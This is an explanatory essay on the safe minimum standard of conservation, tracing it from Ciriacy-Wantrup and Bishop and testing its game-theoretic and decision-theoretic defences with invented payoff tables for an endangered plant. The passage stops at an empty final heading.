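# The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation: Avoiding Irreversible Loss Unless the Cost Is Intolerable

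## What is a safe minimum standard, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The safe minimum standard is a rule from resource economics. It requires a government to keep a species, soil, groundwater basin or other renewable resource above the level at which its loss may become irreversible, unless doing so would cost society intolerably much. That level is the floor, and the exception for intolerable cost is the cost cap. S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup, a German-born agricultural economist at the University of California, proposed the rule in 1952. The American economist Richard Bishop put it in its usual form in 1978.

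Suppose a species of wading bird has fallen to about 1,000 breeding adults, all in one marsh, and a drainage scheme would turn half the marsh into farmland. Biologists expect that a flock of a few dozen would die out whatever anyone did, but they don't know at what number the decline would become unstoppable, and no one knows what the bird may be worth to people a century from now. Under cost-benefit analysis, the usual economic method, the government would put a money value on the bird, weight it by the chance of extinction, and approve the scheme if the expected gains exceeded the expected losses. Under the safe minimum standard, the government would first set a floor, then approve the scheme only if it left the flock above that floor or if saving the bird would be intolerably costly. The floor need not be a head count. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource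 Problems*, suggest setting a minimum breeding population, a minimum area of habitat, and a maximum level of human activity inside that habitat for a single species.

### A farm economist's problem

Ciriacy-Wantrup (1906–1980) came to the subject through farming. He spent boyhood summers on his grandfather's farm in Germany, studied at Berlin, Vienna and Bonn, and wrote his doctoral thesis on the best size for farms in the American Corn Belt. Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, traces his thinking to German farm management, which treated care of the soil as part of running a farm well. German geographers called the opposite *Raubwirtschaft*, or plunder economy. Disaffected with Nazi Germany, he left on a research fellowship and joined the University of California in 1938. He was already writing about the permanence of destructive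 exploitation in an article that year. His main work, *Resource Conservation: Economics and Policies*, was published in 1952, with further editions in 1963 and 1968.

While the book was in press, Ciriacy-Wantrup (1951) wrote a forty-page version for Californian farmers, *Dollars and Sense in Conservation*, which is the plainest account of his aims. It defines conservation as shifting the use of a resource towards the future, and depletion as shifting it towards the present. Conservation in this sense does not mean leaving resources alone, and it can be wasteful. A farmer conserves too much if he spends more labour and money on saving soil than the soil will ever return.

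Economists of the day held that a farmer should choose the plan with the highest present value, meaning the sum of all future profits, each reduced according to how long he must wait for it. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought this unrealistic, chiefly because of the farmer's uncertainty. In his example, an orange grower's best guess for next year's price might be $2.00 a box in both settled and unsettled times, but the outer limits might be $1.50 and $2.50 in settled times and $1.00 and $3.50 in unsettled times. A plan built closely around the best guess looks equally good in both cases, yet in unsettled times it could bankrupt him. He can protect himself with a flexible plan, which he can adjust as he learns more, but not by marking down expected profits to allow for the uncertainty. The flexible plan earns less if his best guess turns out to be right.

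The safe minimum standard applies the same prudence to public policy. A country that depletes a resource beyond recovery loses room to adjust later, so it should accept some expense that may prove needless to avoid an unlikely but very heavy loss. In support, Ciriacy-Wantrup pointed to species and civilisations that had stagnated or perished after becoming too specialised. The analogy is loose, and he granted that nobody could be sure that losing any given acreage of farmland would endanger national prosperity. His argument requires only that the loss could be grave and that later generations could not repair it.

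### Where loss becomes irreversible

The rule does not apply to every resource. Metal ore is a fixed stock that use can only deplete. Renewable resources, which Ciriacy-Wantrup called flow resources, replenish themselves. Sunlight arrives regardless of how people use it. Timber, pasture, fish and groundwater respond to use, and a manager can usually rebuild them after overuse, but some can recover only if rebuilding starts in time. The circular gives the passenger pigeon as a clear example. Once hunters had destroyed the breeding stock, no policy could bring the bird back.

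Ciriacy-Wantrup called the range of depletion where this danger begins the "critical zone," or the "danger zone" in the version for farmers. It takes a different physical form in each resource. Continued overpumping can compact a groundwater basin or draw salt water into it. Gullies can make a field unworkable while the soil between them is still fertile. Ciriacy-Wantrup noted that in some logged forests around the northern Great Lakes, less valuable plants had entirely replaced the valuable ones, so the land could be seriously depleted even if it looked green and had little erosion.

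With enough money, someone could reverse most of these losses by filling the gullies or replanting the forest. Ciriacy-Wantrup was concerned with economic irreversibility, a loss that people could perhaps undo physically but only at a cost that society would not pay. The pigeon's extinction is biologically irreversible as well. Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, stress that economic irreversibility normally sets in first, at a milder degree of depletion. It can also change over time, because Ciriacy-Wantrup made it depend on technology, on what people want and on social institutions. The circular gives the example of soils that farmers had abandoned because restoring them cost too much, then farmed again years later when crop prices rose. Calling a loss economically irreversible is therefore partly a judgement about what a society is prepared to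 pay for.

Seidl and Tisdell combine these ideas in a diagram. The horizontal axis measures how much of the resource remains, starting from zero at the far left. The vertical axis measures the cost of reversal, meaning the cost of bringing the resource back. The marsh bird example, with invented figures, can show how to read the diagram.

1. The curve starts low on the right and climbs towards the left. Restoring the flock to its old size might cost $1 million from 3,000 birds, which would need only some control of predators. From 800 birds, with captive breeding, it might cost $20 million, and from 300 birds $200 million.
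2. At some point the cost passes the most that society would pay. This is the economic threshold, T. If the limit is $60 million, T might lie at about 500 birds.
3. To the left of T reversal is uneconomic, and further left still it becomes biologically impossible. A flock of 400 could recover with enough effort, but nobody will pay for the effort. A flock of 40 may be past all help.
4. To the right of T lies the critical zone, which ends at an upper edge, V. Here reversal still pays, but a further decline could carry the flock across the threshold. V might stand at 900 birds.
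5. The safe minimum standard keeps the flock at V or above. The floor is therefore 900 birds and not 500, and the existing 1,000 leave very little to spare.

Neither T nor V is known exactly. The cost of reversal is uncertain and depends on how fast and how far the stock has to recover. T would move to the left if captive breeding became cheaper or the public grew fonder of the bird. Anyone who uses the diagram to calculate T and then runs the stock down to that level has misunderstood why there is a gap between T and V.

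That gap is a response to a particular kind of ignorance. In 1921, the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the mechanism of chance and can calculate the odds, as in a coin toss, from uncertainty, where they may know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, quote Ciriacy-Wantrup as saying that nearly all the uncertainties in his study were of this second kind, now called Knightian uncertainty. His wording was a little looser than the modern definition because it included cases where people partly know the mechanism of chance. This difference matters for later disputes because partial knowledge may be enough to estimate rough odds.

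In a case like the marsh, we don't know how small the flock can get before it can no longer recover, or whether people in future will have the means and the wish to restore it. Seidl and Tisdell think the safe minimum standard mainly concerns the second question, which is economic and which biology alone cannot settle. Even the first, biological question is hard to answer, because each population differs and would need its own study. In most cases nobody can determine the minimum viable population, the smallest that is likely to survive. Because physical conditions vary so much, Ciriacy-Wantrup thought it usually better to define the standard by practices or conditions, such as contour ploughing or a number of seed trees left standing on each acre, than by one figure for the whole resource.

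### What the floor costs

Ciriacy-Wantrup argued that the safe minimum standard normally costs little. He admitted that staying out of the critical zone would take some effort that later proved unnecessary, and he counted this wasted effort as the cost of the standard. He considered that cost moderate compared with the possible losses, and with what countries spend on defence or on guarding against epidemics, where governments also pay to avoid disasters that may never come. Much of the work was already being done. Farmers in northern and central Europe kept their soils far above the danger zone because it was profitable, and large areas of privately owned American farmland, forest and range were at or above the standard.

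He wrote in the book that the cost would be small in most cases, provided that action came in time and governments used the right tools. Timing matters because a farmer who ploughs along the contour before gullies form changes his habits only slightly, while one who starts afterwards has to rebuild his land. In the invented example, the cost of recovery rises two-hundredfold as the population falls from 3,000 birds to 300. Seidl and Tisdell list changes in technology, land-use practices and education among the inexpensive tools he had in mind.

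Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the premise still holds. They argue that in the 1950s conservation problems were mostly local and most uses of resources probably met the standard, but depletion has since become global and meeting the standard may cost much more. They offer this as a reason for doubt, not as a measurement. The premise is an empirical claim, so it can be true for soil erosion in one county but false for a large predator whose habitat covers half a mountain range.

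Cost also enters the rule in a second way. Once the government has set the standard, it must find the least costly way of meeting it. Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that a standard should be realised "with minimum total social costs", which meant showing both that a practice was effective and that no other practice would achieve the same result at lower cost. For the marsh, officials would compare buying out the drainage scheme, moving it to other land and controlling predators, and would count losses to farmers and neighbours along with public spending. This is cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks the ways of reaching a given goal, whereas cost-benefit analysis also evaluates the goal itself.

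Bishop and Scott blame the name for some of the confusion. Economists associate "standard" with pollution rules that dictate which equipment a power station must install, and they generally regard such rules as wasteful. The safe minimum standard is instead a target, which a government could pursue with taxes or payments as well as prohibitions. Bishop and Scott suggest that "safe minimum state" would have been a better term.

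Ciriacy-Wantrup called the safe minimum standard a first step and a base for others. Once a country has secured it, ordinary economic reasoning applies to further conservation. The country then finds out by trial and error, one change at a time, how far conserving more would raise social returns.

### Two versions of the rule

The 1952 book sets no cost limit on the standard, which "should actually be realized under all conditions". The circular is slightly milder and asks policymakers to strive for the standard under all conditions. The cost proviso came a quarter of a century later, when Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, called for avoiding extinction unless the social costs were unacceptably large. He treated the point at which costs become excessive as a question of distribution between generations. Margolis and Nævdal, who use the other common wording, "intolerably"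 high cost, point out that the proviso doesn't determine how much a society ought to tolerate.

The argument for the rule changed along with the rule itself. Margolis and Nævdal read Ciriacy-Wantrup as reasoning from physical discontinuities, since some resources respond smoothly to use over a wide range but may collapse past a certain zone. Bishop drew on game theory and the worst case a decision-maker might face, a defence that Ready and Bishop (1991) later gave up.

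Bishop and Scott try to reconcile the two versions. They note that Ciriacy-Wantrup described the standard as an objective of conservation policy, and that other objectives could presumably take precedence over it. This reading relies heavily on the word "objective," and the phrase "under all conditions" counts against it. The premise about cost explains the difference better. Someone who believes that the standard is nearly always cheap to meet if action comes early has little need to say what should happen when it is expensive. Bishop was writing about endangered species, for which early action is usually no longer possible, and the cost cap deals with these cases that the original premise leaves out.

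The cost cap also changed what economists argued about. It gave them a reason to measure the cost of meeting the standard, and several later writers treated the standard as an aid to cost-benefit analysis. The Australian economist Rolfe, for example, saw it as a way to flag decisions that deserve a closer look. But Bishop himself had said that deciding what cost is unacceptably large goes beyond economics.

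Seidl and Tisdell object that later work left out two parts of Ciriacy-Wantrup's idea. One was the critical zone. They name four works from the 1990s that seem to treat the threshold as something one can calculate and safely approach, which in the marsh would mean planning for 500 birds instead of 900. The other was the study of institutions, by which Ciriacy-Wantrup meant the laws, customs and markets that shape how people use a resource. He thought this study should come first, and the circular explains why. A farmer on a low income needs money now and cannot wait for the returns on terracing. Property taxes and cash rents that stay fixed through a depression push him to exhaust his soil, and a tenant who may lose his lease has little reason to improve land that someone else will farm. Changing the lease or the tax makes the same floor less costly for him, so anyone who judges whether the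 cost is tolerable without first studying institutions may miss a way to lower it.

The complaint about the critical zone is the stronger of the two, because the standard is not safe without a margin above the threshold. The point about institutions is sound but harder to act on. Ciriacy-Wantrup accepted that such studies could be slow and demanding, and Seidl and Tisdell conclude that the studies will not produce a precise decision rule. They also concede that his writing allows the narrower reading, since he discussed optimisation at length and endorsed valuing costs and revenues in money, while warning of the pitfalls.

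### How it differs from the precautionary principle

The safe minimum standard resembles the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction in the face of serious harm. That principle dates from the 1970s and appears in international agreements, including the Rio Declaration of 1992. Both ideas are based on distrust of confident forecasts and favour keeping options open. Margolis and Nævdal describe the popular form of the precautionary principle as avoiding risks of serious harm altogether, and they count the United States Endangered Species Act among the laws that adopt it.

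The safe minimum standard is narrower than the precautionary principle. According to Seidl and Tisdell, the principle covers a broad range of environmental problems and draws on many kinds of ethical and scientific arguments, while the standard concerns only the conservation of renewable resources that people might destroy for good. Bishop's version of the standard also includes an explicit limit on cost, on which the precautionary principle has no agreed position. This limit doesn't make the standard easy to apply, but it means both sides must discuss what protection costs.

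The standard also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In an ordinary dispute over the marsh, the bird's defenders would have to show that drainage will do serious harm, and they would often fail where knowledge is poor. Under the safe minimum standard, the developer has to show either that the scheme will not take the flock below the floor or, to invoke the cost cap, that the cost of keeping the bird would be intolerable.

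Critics reply that nobody can prove with certainty that a project is harmless, so a strict reading would stop almost any project. Seidl and Tisdell answer that this objection confuses two legal questions, who must prove something and how strong the proof must be. A court or an agency can put the burden on the developer and still accept reasonable evidence rather than certainty. How strict the rule is in practice therefore depends a good deal on the standard of proof, which neither Ciriacy-Wantrup's version nor Bishop's specifies.

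## Does reasoning from the worst case support the rule?

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop both wanted a defence of the safe minimum standard that did not depend on probabilities, because they thought nobody could supply them. They looked for it in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other players do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the founding work in 1944, and other theorists soon adapted it to choices made under uncertainty without an opposing player. In these "games against nature", a person chooses an action, and the loss depends on both that action and which of several possible states of the world turns out to hold. Ciriacy-Wantrup took up the idea while it was still new, and Bishop and Scott quote him as describing the standard in terms of "man playing against nature", in an almost literal sense.

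He had in mind the minimax loss rule, under which a decision-maker chooses the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Writers who count gains instead of losses call the same rule maximin. It requires no probabilities, but it does require a full list of the possible actions and states, and a figure for the loss in every combination.

One example with invented figures can illustrate the whole dispute. Suppose a rare plant grows only in a valley that a company wants to clear. Keeping the plant costs society x, here $10 million, mainly in forgone profit from the valley. The plant matters only because a drug made from it might cure a disease that has no other cure. Uncured, the disease would cost society y, here $300 million. All figures in the tables are in millions of dollars.

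### The insurance game

In his 1978 article, Bishop applied minimax loss to an insurance problem. Everyone in this game knows that a plant holds the cure for a disease, but not whether the disease will ever arrive.

| | Disease never comes | Disease comes | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plant | 10 | 10 | 10 (x) |
| Let it die out | 0 | 300 | 300 (y) |

If society keeps the plant, it loses 10 whether or not the disease comes, because it has the cure ready. If it lets the plant die out, it loses nothing without the disease and 300 with it. Minimax loss picks the option with the smaller worst-case loss, so it favours keeping the plant whenever the cost of keeping it, x, is smaller than the loss from the disease without a cure, y.

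The payment of 10 works like an insurance premium. Society pays it in every case, and in return the large loss cannot happen. Ciriacy-Wantrup and William Phillips had made the same comparison in their study of the California tule elk, a threatened subspecies. In a passage that Bishop and Scott quote, they compared conservation policy to insurance against serious losses that are hard to measure, where the aim is to minimize the greatest possible loss rather than maximize net gain.

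The game suits a species whose use people already understand, such as a wild potato that resists a particular blight. Breeders can be confident of the resistance even if they cannot tell whether the blight will reach their fields.

Bishop and Scott also report the usual criticism that minimax loss is too pessimistic, which the game theorists Luce and Raiffa discussed in 1957. The rule makes sense against a human opponent who gains whatever you lose, because that opponent will look for the move that hurts you most. Nature has no such aim, but anyone who follows the rule prepares for the disease as if an enemy were going to send it. The table would be the same whether the disease struck once in ten years or once in ten thousand.

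### Why Bishop added the cost cap

Bishop (1977) had seen this difficulty before the 1978 article appeared. *The Economics of Endangered Species* describes a hypothetical species whose extinction could cost at most $300 million and whose protection would cost $299,999,999 for certain. The minimax loss rule requires society to pay for the protection. Society would then be one dollar better off if the worst happened, and almost $300 million worse off if the extinction turned out to be harmless. Bishop objected that nobody lives like this, because people and governments take risks when safety becomes too expensive. People drive cars and start businesses, and governments limit what they spend on defence and public health.

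Minimax loss is hard to defend even as an ideal, because it lets a one-dollar improvement in the worst case outweigh any sacrifice in all the other cases. A strict defender could reply that people are often reckless, so what they do doesn't prove what they ought to do, but the example does not depend on how people behave.

Bishop also doubted that anyone could fill in the table, because the value of a species depends on future discoveries and on what people will come to want. Some American states had paid bounties on horseshoe crabs as pests, but medical researchers found them useful for detecting bacterial toxins. A century before he wrote, the Plains Indians had relied on the bison for food, shelter and clothing. By the 1970s Americans valued it for its beauty, its history and its genes, which were useful in cattle breeding. Chemists had screened only about 2 per cent of the world's flowering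 plants for alkaloids, the family of compounds that includes morphine and quinine.

In a real case, then, nobody could confidently write 300 in the bottom row, because the true figure might be 3 or 30,000. Bishop concluded that when protection is expensive, we may not even know whether it is the minimax choice. If keeping the plant costs 10, the analyst needs to believe only that the worst loss would exceed 10, but if it costs 200, he has to believe that the loss would exceed 200, which is a much stronger claim.

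A low cost weakens both objections. It leaves more room for error in estimating the loss, and it makes caution less wasteful, since a society that pays 10 and never meets the disease has wasted only 10. Bishop compared the decision to buying fire insurance, an idea he credited to Ciriacy-Wantrup. His cost proviso follows the same reasoning as a householder who will usually buy the policy if the premium is small, but may prefer to live with the risk if the premium is unacceptably large.

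This is where the cost cap comes from in theory. Minimax loss never justifies paying more than y, but that limit is too high, as the $299,999,999 example shows, and nobody knows what y is. Bishop replaced it with a judgement about x. He expected x to be low for most species because avoiding extinction requires only a remnant population. For the California condor, then down to about 50 birds, he estimated the cost at less than $3 million a year, mostly from oil that would have to stay in the ground under the nesting area. He did not try to put a value on the condor. He thought economists should measure the premium and help people see it in proportion.

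Preserving a species differs from buying fire insurance in two ways. An insurer sets its premium from the record of thousands of fires, so the price reflects the risk. The profit given up by leaving a valley uncleared is unrelated to the chance of an epidemic, so a species that is cheap to save may be either worthless or vital. A fire policy also pays out if the house burns down, whereas a preserved plant may turn out to contain no cure.

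### The lottery game

Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, showed how much depends on that assumption about the cure. In their lottery game, the disease is certain but nobody knows whether the plant holds the cure, so keeping the plant is like buying a ticket that may not win.

| | Plant holds the cure | Plant holds no cure | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
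| Keep the plant | 10 | 310 | 310 (x + y) |
| Let it die out | 300 | 300 | 300 (y) |

If the plant holds the cure, preserving it costs society 10 and avoids a loss of 300. If it doesn't, society pays the 10 and still suffers the disease, for a total loss of 310. Letting the plant die out means a loss of 300 either way. Minimax loss now favours extinction, because its worst case is 300 rather than 310, and the same holds for any positive cost of preservation.

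In the lottery game, minimax loss favours extinction at any price above zero. If keeping the plant cost one dollar, the worst loss would be $300,000,001 instead of $300 million, so the rule would let the plant go extinct. By the same reasoning, a government should refuse to pay for medical research on any existing disease, because research that fails adds its own cost to the cost of the disease. Yet in the insurance game, the rule justified spending almost $300 million. Minimax loss makes the worst outcome as mild as possible. It is not a general rule of caution, because where no action can rule out the disaster, the only way to make the worst outcome milder is to save money.

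Ready and Bishop considered the two games equally plausible. They concluded that the safe minimum standard, despite its intuitive appeal, "cannot be motivated by game theory".

The difficulty is worse than a tie between two models, because most endangered species resemble the plant in the lottery game. Nobody has shown that they are useful for anything in particular. Cancer and leukaemia already exist, but we don't know which untested plants, if any, would help against them. We also don't have to choose between the games, since a single payoff table can include the uncertainty from each.

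| | No disease | Disease, and the plant holds the cure | Disease, and the plant holds no cure | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plant | 10 | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Let it die out | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If the plant may not contain the cure, minimax loss favours extinction, as it does in the lottery game, even though the disease may never come.

A rescue that might fail has the same effect. Bishop observed in 1977 that the condor population showed no sign of recovering despite measures to protect it, and he admitted in a footnote that he had oversimplified by leaving this risk out. If the plant could die out even after society had spent the 10, trying to save it could again end in a loss of 310. The insurance game supports the standard only when both the cure and the rescue are certain, which is seldom true for an endangered species.

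The answer also changes with the number of species in the decision. Bishop recognised that his approach dealt with one species at a time and that the costs of saving many could add up. Suppose that twenty plants are at risk, each costs 10 to keep, and exactly one holds the cure, though nobody knows which. Taken singly, each plant is a lottery ticket, and minimax loss would let it go. Keeping all twenty costs 200 and secures the cure, so the worst loss is 200 instead of the 300 lost without a cure. Keeping nineteen is the worst plan, because the loss is 490 if the missing plant held the cure. So minimax loss can favour saving all the species when officials decide on them together, but abandoning every one when they decide case by case.

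### Regret in place of loss

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, replied that the problem was the decision rule, not game theory. He treated the insurance game and the lottery game as parts of a larger game that society plays against nature over time, and attributed their opposite results to the different kinds of uncertainty in each. He proposed replacing minimax loss with minimax regret, which compares each outcome with what the best choice would have achieved in hindsight.

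The calculation for the insurance game goes as follows.

1. Suppose the disease never comes. The best choice would have been to let the plant die out, at a loss of 0. Keeping it costs 10, so the regret from keeping it is 10.
2. Suppose the disease comes. The best choice would have been to keep the plant, at a loss of 10. Letting it die out costs 300, so the regret from letting it die out is 290.
3. The worst regret is 10 for keeping the plant and 290 for letting it die out, so society should keep it.

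In the lottery game, if the plant holds the cure, the best choice would have been to keep it, at a loss of 10, so letting it die out carries a regret of 300 − 10 = 290. If it holds no cure, the best choice would have been to let it die out, at a loss of 300, so keeping it carries a regret of 310 − 300 = 10. These are the same figures as before, so one regret table serves for both games.

| | Keeping the plant proves needless | Keeping the plant proves worthwhile | Worst regret |
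|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plant | 10 | 0 | 10 (x) |
| Let it die out | 0 | 290 | 290 (y − x) |

Society should keep the plant when x is smaller than y − x, that is, when x is smaller than y/2. If y is 300, x must be smaller than 150.

The two loss tables show why the games now lead to the same choice. When keeping the plant proves needless, the losses are 10 and 0 in the insurance game, and 310 and 300 in the lottery game. The only difference is an extra 300 in both rows, the loss from a disease that society will suffer whatever it does about the plant. Palmini appeals to an axiom of the mathematician John Milnor called bonus invariance, which requires that adding the same amount to every entry in a column not change the choice. If rain will spoil a farmer's hay whether or not he carries an umbrella, the price of hay should not affect whether he carries one. Calculating regret subtracts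 these unavoidable losses, but minimax loss leaves them in, so the extra 300 reverses the choice.

This is a good argument, although it assumes the figures measure how much each loss hurts. If they are sums of money, an unavoidable loss may matter after all, because a country already paying for an epidemic may find it harder to spare another $10 million.

Palmini also objects that minimax loss ignores the social cost of a wrong choice. Bishop's own example supports this objection. With protection at $299,999,999 and a possible loss of $300 million, the worst regret is $299,999,999 for keeping the species and one dollar for letting it go, so minimax regret lets it go and avoids the absurd result. Minimax regret is also unaffected by the doubts that upset the insurance game. Even if the disease, the cure and the success of the rescue are all uncertain, the worst regret for keeping the plant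 stays at 10, because a useless attempt can waste no more than that, and the worst regret for letting it die out stays at 290.

But minimax regret does not always protect more species. The following table compares the two rules when keeping the plant costs 10 and when it costs 200, with y still at 300.

| Game and cost of keeping | Worst loss: keep / let go | Minimax loss favours | Worst regret: keep / let go | Minimax regret favours |
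|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, x = 10 | 10 / 300 | Keeping | 10 / 290 | Keeping |
| Lottery, x = 10 | 310 / 300 | Letting go | 10 / 290 | Keeping |
| Insurance, x = 200 | 200 / 300 | Keeping | 200 / 100 | Letting go |
| Lottery, x = 200 | 500 / 300 | Letting go | 200 / 100 | Letting go |

In the insurance game with x at 200, minimax loss still favours keeping the plant, because the largest possible loss is 200 with the plant and 300 without it. Minimax regret favours letting it go, because keeping it could waste 200, while losing it could leave society at most 100 worse off than keeping it. Switching from minimax loss to minimax regret means giving up species that cost between 150 and 300 to save in the insurance game, but saving those that cost less than 150 in the lottery game, where minimax loss would save none.

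We cannot determine by arithmetic which rule is right when x is 200. Someone who wants above all to avoid an uncured epidemic will prefer minimax loss, while someone who minds avoidable mistakes in both directions will prefer minimax regret. Neither rule accounts for likelihood. An expected-value calculation would give the limit of y/2 if there were an even chance of the plant being needed and supplying the cure, but minimax regret sets the same limit even when the chance is one in a million.

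Palmini concluded that minimax regret gives the safe minimum standard a consistent justification and puts the burden of argument on the developer. He added that the protection is not absolute, because it depends on how large a benefit society gives up by not developing. Minimax regret therefore implies a cost cap, which Bishop had to add as a separate condition.

This cap equals half of y, a figure Bishop had said nobody could supply. Who bears the burden of argument also depends on what people presume about y. If everyone presumes at the outset that extinction could cause very large losses, a developer who would lose 10 has to show that the worst loss is below 20. Without that presumption, the burden stays with the plant's defenders, who must first show that the worst loss is above 20. Palmini's conclusion therefore needs a presumption of large losses, which the regret table cannot provide.

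The same holds where economists have used regret outside conservation. In *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, Clarke (2015) argues that minimax regret can justify the widespread presumption in favour of climate policy when the losses from inaction are large relative to the policy's cost. People again have to settle whether the losses are that large before they can use the rule.

### Who draws up the table?

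Minimax regret has its own weakness, because adding an option that nobody takes can change the choice between the others. In the insurance game with x at 200, minimax regret favours letting the plant die out. Suppose a third option is to farm the plant on a large scale and stockpile the drug. This would cost 250, but if the disease came, sales of the drug abroad would bring in 190, leaving a loss of 60. The smallest possible loss if the disease comes is then 60 instead of 200. The worst regret becomes 240 for letting the plant die out, 250 for building the stockpile, and 200 for only keeping the plant, so minimax regret now favours keeping it.

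Minimax regret now favours keeping the plant, even though nobody will build the stockpile. Minimax loss avoids this oddity because an action's worst loss does not depend on which other actions are available. Each rule breaks a requirement that seems reasonable, so choosing between them means deciding which requirement matters less.

For similar reasons, Seidl and Tisdell argue that Palmini did not rescue the game-theoretic defence. People can still dispute the choice of game and decision rule, which both involve values, and minimax regret still requires estimates of uncertain costs and benefits. Seidl and Tisdell also point out that people may reasonably disagree about which outcomes are possible. A pharmacologist and a farmer might list different possibilities for the same valley without either being irrational. But they can't each act on their own list, because the plant will either survive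 or be lost for both of them.

Their point about the choice of game is the weakest of these. Whether a disease already exists is a question of fact, and minimax regret gives the same answer in the insurance game and the lottery game. The choice of decision rule is a value judgement, as the case with x at 200 shows. The need for valuations is the most serious problem in practice. If y were 15 instead of 300, minimax regret would select extinction in both games, even with x at 10.

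Ready and Bishop were therefore right about minimax loss, the rule Bishop had relied on, but their conclusion about game theory as a whole was too broad. In both games, minimax regret supports keeping the species when the cost of protection is known and is small compared with any plausible loss. That support depends on Ciriacy-Wantrup's two starting premises, that the standard usually costs little and that the loss could be very large, and game theory provides no evidence for either.

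Uncertainty about the cost of protection can also count against the species. Both games treat x as a known sum, and Bishop said that his example assumed this. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns against removing the worst case where doing so would impose high risks and costs, give up large benefits or possible "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. Suppose the company wants the valley for a reservoir, and that without the reservoir a drought could raise the cost of keeping the plant from 10 to 400. In the insurance game, the worst loss is then 400 if the plant is kept and 300 if it is let go, and the worst regrets are 400 and 290. Adding this one possible outcome makes both rules favour extinction.

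Bishop and Scott, who defend the safe minimum standard, accept much of this. They doubt that the worst conceivable outcome is enough to justify a choice, and they look for further support in axioms of rational choice and in fairness between generations. Fairness matters because both games treat society as a single player who pays the 10 and may later suffer the 300, which neither decision rule can correct. In most real cases, people alive today would pay to keep the plant, and people not yet born would suffer the disease.

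## Can the rule be justified by fairness or by the limits of knowledge?

Most economists would assign a rough probability to each outcome for the valley with the rare plant and choose the action with the best average result, rather than use game theory. Heal and Millner (2017) trace this approach to the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he proved that anyone who follows a few principles of consistent choice, none of which mention probability, acts as if he held definite probabilities. These are called subjective because they measure the person's own degree of belief. On this view, a government that claims to have no probabilities for an extinction is either inconsistent or has some that it hasn't written down.

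Bishop and Scott reply that nobody can supply the numbers for an endangered species. Each extinction is a unique event, so there is no record of how often such losses prove costly. Ecologists often don't even know what a species does in its ecosystem. Savage's theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because a consistent person can assign almost any probability to an event. One minister might put the chance that the plant holds a cure at one in ten and another at one in a million, and both could satisfy all of Savage's principles.

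### Choosing without odds

An old approach is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Bishop and Scott show that the resulting probabilities depend on how the analyst lists the possibilities, even when the facts are the same. Suppose a dam will cool a river where a species of fish cannot spawn below a certain temperature. Silt from the dam may also create new spawning grounds in warmer water downstream. If the analyst lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is one half. If the analyst splits survival into two outcomes, one where the water stays warm enough and one where the fish survive because of the new spawning grounds, the chance of extinction falls to one third.

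In 1972 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz worked out how a rational person could choose with no basis for probabilities at all. They set four requirements, which in plain terms are these:

1. Withdrawing an option that nobody would choose does not change the choice among the others.
2. Renaming the actions or the states of the world changes nothing.
3. If two states give the same result as each other under every available action, they count as one state.
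4. An action that does at least as well as another in every state ranks at least as high.

It follows that only the best and worst outcomes of each action matter. Suppose one action has a good outcome in state A and a bad one in states B and C, while another has a bad outcome in A and a good one in B and C. Under each action, B and C have the same outcome, so they can be merged into one state. Each action then has a good outcome in one state and a bad outcome in the other, so the two are equally good. A good outcome in two states out of three is therefore no better than a good outcome in one. Now take an action with a good outcome in A, a middling one in B and a bad one in C. It can be no better than an action with a good outcome in both A and B, and no worse than one with a good outcome only in A. Those two are equally good, so the middling outcome makes no difference.

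Arrow and Hurwicz left open how much weight to give the worst outcome relative to the best. A cautious person may look only at the worst, which is the minimax loss rule, and an optimist may look only at the best. Both satisfy all four requirements. Bishop and Scott accept that the requirements don't require caution. They use the result to answer the charge that minimax loss is irrationally conservative. It does answer that charge, but it also implies that looking only at the best outcome is rational.

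Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, applied the result to a government whose expert advisers hold widely different beliefs. They argue that rational choice in such a case depends on the extremes of the range, rather than the middle, which analysts usually plan around. They examined what this would mean for global warming policy, using the economist William Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy. If, hypothetically, one expert expects warming to cost 1 per cent of income and another expects 20 per cent, a plan built around 10 per cent assumes a loss that neither expects.

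But expert disagreement rarely amounts to total ignorance. If ninety-nine advisers agree and one dissents, requirement 3 merges the ninety-nine into a single state, so the dissenter counts as much as all of them together. A government with any reason to trust some advisers more than others has information that Arrow and Hurwicz assumed it lacked.

The result also gives the safe minimum standard less support than Woodward and Bishop hoped. When both the disease and the cure are uncertain, keeping the plant means a loss of $10 million at best and $310 million at worst, while letting it die out means a loss of nothing at best and $300 million at worst. Extinction loses less in both cases, so no rule based only on the best and worst outcomes favours keeping the plant, however cautious the person using it. Minimax regret favours keeping it, but violates requirement 1, as the stockpile example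 showed. The defence from Arrow and Hurwicz and the defence from regret therefore can't both be right.

Later theorists allowed for caution while still using probabilities. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a person who can give a range of probabilities but not a single one, and who judges each action by its worst average result within that range. Suppose the plant certainly holds the cure, and the chance of the disease is between 1 and 10 per cent. The average loss from letting the plant die out is then between $3 million and $30 million. The cautious person acts on the $30 million figure and pays $10 million to keep the plant. If better evidence lowered the top of the range to 2 per cent, the highest average loss would fall to $6 million and he would let the plant die out. This is a better basis for policy than the pure worst case because evidence can change the answer.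 But it still requires a value for the loss, which Bishop thought nobody had.

### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

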